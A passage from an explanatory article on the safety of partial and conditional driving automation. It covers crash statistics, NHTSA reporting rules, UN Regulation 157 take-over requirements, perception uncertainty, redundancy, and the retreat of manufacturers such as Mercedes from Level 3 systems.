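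In this example the city is four times as dangerous as the motorway, so the mix of roads alone could make the system look at most four times as safe. If the real ratio is similar, something else must explain the rest of Tesla's sixfold gap. Autopilot may prevent some crashes. Drivers may also switch it off when the road gets difficult, so that the most dangerous kilometres on any type of road count as manual driving.

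In late 2025, Tesla began publishing crash figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) that separate highways from other roads. This partly accounts for differences in road type, but drivers still choose when to use the system, and outsiders cannot check the underlying data.

Other manufacturers make claims that are even harder to interpret. General Motors said in October 2025 that customers had driven 700 million miles with Super Cruise without a reported crash attributed to the technology. But the driver is responsible for whatever the system misses, so if the car failed to brake and the driver didn't notice, the crash might well be attributed to the driver.

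### The federal crash reports

NHTSA has collected its own crash reports since June 2021, when it issued a standing general order to manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles. For partial automation, a company had to report a crash if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of it and if the crash:

- killed someone or sent someone to hospital;
- involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
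- set off an airbag; or
- left a vehicle needing a tow.

The company had to file a first report within one day of learning of the crash, with details such as the place, road type, speed, injuries and a description of events. It could ask NHTSA to keep some details confidential, including the description and the software version.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days to report crashes and dropped the requirement to report partial-automation crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. The change reduces paperwork for minor crashes, but it also means that counts from before and after it are not directly comparable. If reports fell in the second half of 2025, the new rule could explain some or all of the decrease. A fair comparison requires removing the tow-only crashes from the earlier period.

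The order was meant to alert NHTSA quickly to possible defects, and a count of crashes is enough for that. Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance that cars travelled with the system on, which the order does not require companies to report. This is one reason why Tesla's far larger number of reports does not show that its system is more dangerous than Ford's.

In 2024 Kusano and colleagues compared the crash rate of Waymo's driverless taxis with that of human drivers, in a study that PARTS describes. They used reports filed under the order and could calculate a rate because Waymo's mileage was available. They still had to correct for crashes that human drivers never report to the police.

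### Why the two designs look so different

At least four explanations could account for the contrast between AEB and partial automation:

1. AEB leaves people driving as before, whereas partial automation makes them less attentive. It would then prevent some crashes and cause others, with little overall effect.
2. People use partial automation mostly on motorways, where there are few crashes per kilometre to prevent.
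3. AEB and lane departure prevention in the same cars already prevent many of the crashes that partial automation could have prevented.
4. The benefit is real, but the studies were too small, too old or too poorly informed about use to detect it.

The second explanation is almost certainly part of the answer, since it follows from where people use these systems. It also makes the fourth more likely, because detecting a small effect on total crashes requires a very large study. The first has some support from studies of attention, but hardly any from crash rates. The third is plausible for front-to-rear crashes, since AEB has already prevented about half of them.

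Each explanation implies a different result when crashes with the system on and off are compared on the same stretch of road. If inattention cancels out the benefit, the overall crash rate should be about the same, but with fewer crashes from tailgating or drifting out of the lane and more in which cars hit stationary vehicles without braking. Crashes into stationary vehicles would probably become more common as owners got used to the system. If safe roads are the main reason, the crash rate should be clearly lower with the system on, even though the total number of crashes hardly changes. If AEB already prevents most of the crashes the system could prevent, any improvement should be in crashes that AEB doesn't address. If the studies were too small to detect a benefit, one should appear as more data are collected.

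Testing these predictions would require records of when each car had the system on, and of the road, speed, weather, driver and length of ownership. Researchers would also need records of every crash above a fixed severity, including those in the minute after the driver switched the system off. Manufacturers hold much of this information for connected cars. PARTS wants to add data on use to its future studies, which would be a big improvement, but Tesla is not a partner.

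A randomised trial would fully solve the problem of drivers choosing when to use the system, whereas even detailed records would not. A manufacturer could switch partial automation on for half of its new cars, chosen at random, and delay it by a year for the rest, with AEB active in all the cars. Researchers would then compare all motorway crashes in the two groups, whether or not the system was on at the time.

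Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 1,400 motorway crashes in each group. If there is one crash per four million km and each car drives 8,000 km a year on motorways, each group would need roughly 700,000 cars for a year. Only a large manufacturer, or several together, could run such a trial, but the main drawback for owners in the second group would be waiting a year for a convenience feature.

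## What would let a car do without the driver as fallback?

Whether a car can do without a supervising driver depends largely on how long it can keep driving safely after something goes wrong. A supervising driver is supposed to be ready to brake at once. If the driver is reading an email, the car has to manage alone until they are ready to take over, and if nobody is at the wheel, until it has stopped somewhere safe.

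### Ten seconds of driving, three seconds of foresight

Engineers commonly allow a driver 5 to 10 seconds to take over reliably, but a car can reliably predict the traffic around it for only 2 or 3 seconds. After that, other drivers may have braked, changed lane or responded to the car itself, and there are too many possibilities for the car to plan one safe path.

The gap would matter less if the car could predict sensor failures ten seconds ahead. Perception software can measure how well it is working now, for example by checking whether the radar and camera disagree by more than their usual errors, but it can't predict that a cable will break. Some problems are predictable, such as dirt building up on a lens or a low sun beyond the next bend, but designers can't count on having a warning.

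If all the sensors on a car travelling at 120 km/h fail together, its last picture of the traffic is useful for at most three seconds, or 100 metres. A driver who needs ten seconds to take over will do so after 333 metres, so the car covers at least 233 metres without usable information about the traffic. A car whose driver isn't watching must therefore keep a minimum ability to perceive the road until the driver has taken over or the car has stopped.

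A car can cope with losing part of its perception by slowing down. If rain cuts the range of its sensors to 60 metres, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within that range from about 80 km/h. Slowing from 120 to 80 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds, so the car can adjust its speed while its prediction of the traffic is still roughly valid.

People can't predict traffic much further ahead either. They manage because they keep looking and correct each prediction before it goes badly wrong.

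### What perception software can be wrong about

A car's picture of its surroundings can be uncertain in three ways:

- State uncertainty concerns where an object is, how big it is and how fast it is moving.
- Existence uncertainty concerns whether the object is there at all.
- Class uncertainty concerns what the object is, such as a pedestrian, a lorry or a cardboard box.

Software has sound statistical methods for state and existence. To track existence, it first predicts the probability that the object will be there at the next reading:

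p′ = p_S·p + p_B·(1 − p)

Here p is the current probability, p_S is the chance that an existing object stays in view, and p_B is the chance that a new one appears. The software then adjusts p′ using the sensor data.

Suppose p = 0.9, p_S = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, and the sensor detects a real vehicle in 90% of readings and gives no false detections. A single reading without the vehicle lowers the probability from 90% to 45%, and a second lowers it to 8%. At ten readings a second, this drop takes a fifth of a second. The low probability is correct if the vehicle has turned off the road, but wrong if spray has weakened the sensor. Unless the software detects that the 90% detection rate no longer holds, it will stop tracking a real lorry.

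Confidence in an object's class is harder to estimate. A classifier typically gives a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but may not be one. Of the objects it scores at 0.9, far fewer than 90% may be classified correctly. An object unlike any in the training data may also get a high score for the wrong class.

Perception has improved greatly since the mid-2010s, when cars needed very detailed maps to make sense of signs and lane markings. Neural networks now recognise far more kinds of object, and some systems work with simpler maps. But even a better camera can fail without warning, which remains the basic problem. Cars also can't yet reliably measure how well they are perceiving the road at a given moment, as the crashes in fog and glare that NHTSA is investigating show.

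Forecasting has made some progress too. De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (*Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, 2024) built a prototype that estimates how soon a car's partial automation will become fit or unfit to drive, and shows the driver that time. They treated the automation as a black box and recorded where it was available during 20 hours of driving on Swedish roads. They then tested the prototype during 70 hours of driving on a different route with seven professional test drivers.

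Such a system can warn that a roundabout or a stretch without lane markings is coming, which would make many take-overs less hurried. It relies on road features known in advance, so it can't warn of the broken cable. The prototype also had no live weather or traffic data.

### What Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international requirements for conditional automation on motorways and similar roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a barrier separates the two directions. It calls a take-over request a "transition demand". If a driver at 120 km/h does not respond to one, the car behaves as follows:

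| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Shows a symbol and adds a sound or vibration; stops any film on its own screen | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the request more urgent, always with vibration | 133 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | 333 m |
| About 18 s | Stands still, if it brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally use | 472 m |

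If a limit, such as a motorway exit, is known in advance, the car must ask the driver to take over while it still has room to stop before the limit. In this example, that means asking at least 470 metres before it.

A car can reach a hazard before the ten seconds are up. When something unexpected comes up, the car only has to make its request once it detects the problem, and at 120 km/h a broken-down car 100 metres ahead is three seconds away. In such cases the regulation relies on the car, which must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates. At 120 km/h, its sensors must reach at least 130 metres. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 111 of those metres, which leaves about 0.6 seconds to react.

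Stopping within 100 metres requires braking at 5.6 m/s². A collision counts as imminent if the car can't avoid it by braking at less than 5 m/s², and the car must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving if appropriate. The Ford in San Antonio didn't have to meet this requirement, and its cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary cars at that speed.

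The car must also check that the driver is available, but it has far longer to do so than with partial automation. It may treat a driver as available if it has detected signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements in the last 30 seconds. After that, it may warn the driver for up to 15 seconds before it makes a take-over request. Including the time allowed for responding to that request, someone who falls asleep could travel for 55 seconds before the car starts to stop, which is two kilometres at 130 km/h. Under the rules for partial automation, a car starts to stop within 18 seconds of the driver looking away. The longer delay is acceptable only because the car is supposed to be driving competently throughout.

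The car also gains more authority over the controls. With driver assistance, the driver's input normally prevails. Under Regulation 157, the driver can still override the system, but the car may weaken or suppress an input that the system calculates would cause an imminent collision. This protects a dozing driver who slumps onto the wheel, but a false detection could briefly block a correct input.

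### From 60 to 130 km/h

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted them to traffic jams. UN members adopted a limit of 130 km/h in June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), and it took effect the following January. GlobalAutoRegs records that during drafting, Switzerland's expert called the change counterproductive because the country was revising its traffic rules for 60 km/h, and that the experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it.

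Above 60 km/h, a car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally to reach the hard shoulder or a slower lane. A car that stops in its lane is a nuisance in a traffic jam, but on a fast motorway another car's partial automation may fail to detect it.

### Stepping down to supervision

An uncertain car could keep steering and ask the driver only to watch. For example, a person standing on the hard shoulder may step into the road, but the car can handle everything else. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested this with 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator.

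The simulated car drove itself at up to 120 km/h while the participants did a visual task on a screen. Six times in about 28 minutes, six seconds before reaching an uncertain situation, the car asked them to monitor the road. Half of the participants only had to watch the road, and the other half also had to put their hands on the wheel. In four of the six situations nothing happened. In the other two, a person or a trailer-mounted compressor moved into the lane two seconds after the request, leaving four seconds to act. Another 16 people drove the same route manually.

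| | Eyes only | Eyes and hands | Manual driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to intervene after the danger began | 2.24 s | 1.94 s | 1.70 s |
| Did not intervene | 10 of 33 cases | 2 of 20 cases | None |

Two seconds of watching was not enough to prepare participants to take over driving. They did not intervene in nearly a quarter of the cases with automation, and some said they had expected the car to deal with the danger.

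Holding the wheel seems to help, but the difference between 30% and 10% could be due to chance. Gold and colleagues also grouped people by what they did rather than what they were told to do, so those who chose to hold the wheel may have been more careful anyway. The comparison with manual driving is more reliable, though the manual group was small. If anything, it favors automation, because the researchers excluded manual drivers who had moved away from the hazard before it became dangerous, about a fifth of the manual cases.

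A real car would have braked as a last resort, so not all of these cases would have become crashes. Participants found the arrangement comfortable and useful, though not very safe. This is awkward for a designer, because what buyers might like about the arrangement is also why it fails.

Under Regulation 157, when the system is turned off, the car must not automatically switch to any function that continuously steers or controls speed. It may phase out its steering support gradually, and emergency braking stays on.

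### A second way to do everything

A supervising driver is a spare part for almost every system in the car. If the power fails, a person can usually still turn the wheel and press the brake pedal, because both have a mechanical or hydraulic connection. A car that drives unsupervised needs its own replacements, at least until it has stopped:

| What fails | What a supervising driver provides | A typical replacement |
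| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | Eyes | Different kinds of sensor with overlapping views and separate processors |
| Braking | A foot on the pedal | A second unit that can build up brake pressure |
| Steering | Hands on the wheel | A second set of motor windings with its own controller |
| Power | Muscle | A second battery and circuit |

Using different kinds of sensor helps because they fail in different ways. If one camera of a stereo pair breaks, the other can still recognise vehicles and lane markings, and radar or lidar (which uses laser light) can measure how far away they are.

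Regulation 157 does not prescribe this list, but it requires the car to keep driving after an ordinary failure while the driver takes over, and the manufacturer must show the approval authority how. The options it names include a separate back-up system and continuing in a reduced mode. After a severe and very rare failure, such as a complete loss of power, the car may begin its minimal risk manoeuvre at once and only has to aim at a safe handover. In those cases the driver is still partly the fallback, perhaps without warning.

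Duplicating parts works only if they fail separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car has two steering channels and each fails once per 100,000 hours. If one fails and the car needs 20 seconds to stop, the chance that the other fails in that time is about one in 18 million. The car would lose both channels this way about once in 900 billion hours. But if 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared software error or water in a connector, the car loses its steering about once in ten million hours. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes, and adding a third channel with the same weakness would not reduce that risk.

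Törngren and colleagues add two objections to duplicating the main driving software. Proving two copies of a very complex program safe is as hard as proving one safe. And if two different programs disagree about whether there is a lorry ahead, something has to decide which is right. They propose a main channel for normal driving and a simpler one, built differently, that only has to bring the car to a safer state. Like a program that only limits braking, the simpler channel is easier to check, but it still has to detect when the main channel is wrong so that it can take over.

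### Who still wants to sell it?

Few cars with conditional automation are for sale, though the rules for it are in place. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, 59 countries and other parties apply Regulation 157.

Mercedes-Benz had the most visible product, Drive Pilot. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, it met the international requirements in December 2021 and went on sale in Germany in May 2022, initially for traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The company later raised the limit to 95 km/h, but only in Germany (Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz upgrades ADAS for the 2026 S-Class* gives the same figures). In the United States, the system worked on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that American buyers paid for the hardware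 and then $2,500 a year. For an owner who spent 100 hours a year in suitable traffic jams, the annual fee alone would have come to $25 for each hour of looking away from the road.

Mercedes left the system out of this year's revised S-Class, citing weak demand and high production costs. It had also ended its contract with the lidar supplier Luminar, which later went bankrupt. In November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company had been too early.

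Reports differ on what Mercedes plans next. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* says the company intends to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz says Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h, and cites statements from January, June and October, none of which gives a launch date. Auto.cz's account is better documented, but both could be true if Mercedes has only made Level 3 a lower priority.

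For now, Mercedes is expanding partial automation. Adnkronos' *Mercedes-Benz MB.DRIVE* reports that the company's hands-free motorway system, for speeds up to 130 km/h, is due in Germany by the end of 2026, and that a version that also handles city streets will follow in the first half of 2027. Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, says selected Californian owners get early access in December.

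BMW is dropping Level 3 from the 7 Series too, but General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would introduce eyes-off driving in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved two cars for a conditional automation pilot, a Changan for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Companies were to operate these cars, so the pilot is more a trial than a sales launch.

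The manufacturers' retreat is weak evidence about safety, because their reasons are mostly commercial. Drive Pilot let drivers look away only at low speeds, but most people would rather be relieved of driving on long, fast stretches.

### Taxis with nobody to ask

In a driverless taxi, automatic stopping replaces the driver in an emergency, and remote assistance helps when the car is stuck.

A car with remote assistance must still handle every urgent hazard itself, because at city speed it travels well over 50 metres before the assistant has answered a request and understood the video. The assistant can contribute judgement once the car has slowed or stopped.

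Remote help can also fail for many cars at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's taxis could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some first sent a request for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed. Taxis stood waiting for confirmation that a driver on board would not have needed, and this added to the congestion.

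Stopping can go wrong as well. In October 2023, also in San Francisco, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Its software had misjudged the collision and carried out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk when any movement did harm, whereas a person would very probably have got out to look.

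Taxi companies have advantages that a carmaker lacks. They choose which streets the cars use, clean and inspect the sensors, and can withdraw the whole fleet before a storm. They can also spread the cost of duplicate equipment over many hours of driving a day, whereas a private car is parked most of the time.

In June 2026 UN members adopted rules for fully automated driving. The rules, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Regulation 185, cover everything from light vehicles to lorries and buses. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and keep reporting on its performance after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on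 Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

### Skip conditional automation, or extend it?

The technical case for skipping Level 3 is strongest at motorway speed. A car that meets Regulation 157 at 130 km/h already stops for obstacles, withstands most single failures and can pull over if nobody responds. The manufacturer has paid for much of what Level 4 needs, but the driver must still stay awake. Take-over experiments suggest that some drivers will take over late or badly, so each request to take over adds a risk that a well-executed stop might avoid.

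The driver is still useful for keeping the journey going. A car without one has to stop whenever it meets a situation it can't handle, such as sudden snow, and stops on a motorway are dangerous too. Suppose a system makes one take-over request per 100 km. Each request could end in a stop if there is no driver, compared with one stop per 50,000 km if there is a driver and 0.2% of drivers need more than ten seconds to take over, as in the earlier estimate for an urgent take-over. Skipping Level 3 therefore works only once a car very rarely meets a situation it can't handle on its route.

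Extending automated driving gradually lets manufacturers learn in conditions where mistakes do the least harm. In a jam at 60 km/h, the car needs a sensor range of only 46 metres, and stopping in the lane seldom surprises anyone. Raising the maximum speed in steps, after enough driving at each speed, would be a sensible way to find errors that nobody predicted. However, few customers will pay for a system that works only at low speeds, and without customers there is little driving to learn from. Fleets like those in the Chinese pilot could avoid this problem.

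Skipping Level 3 still leaves the driver as the fallback until Level 4 arrives. In the meantime, Mercedes will sell partial automation that covers more roads and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at motorway speed. Its customers will spend those years supervising a system that rarely fails, a task people do badly. A manufacturer that considers a ten-second handover too risky should explain why it is safer to expect the same driver to react within one or two seconds, without being asked.
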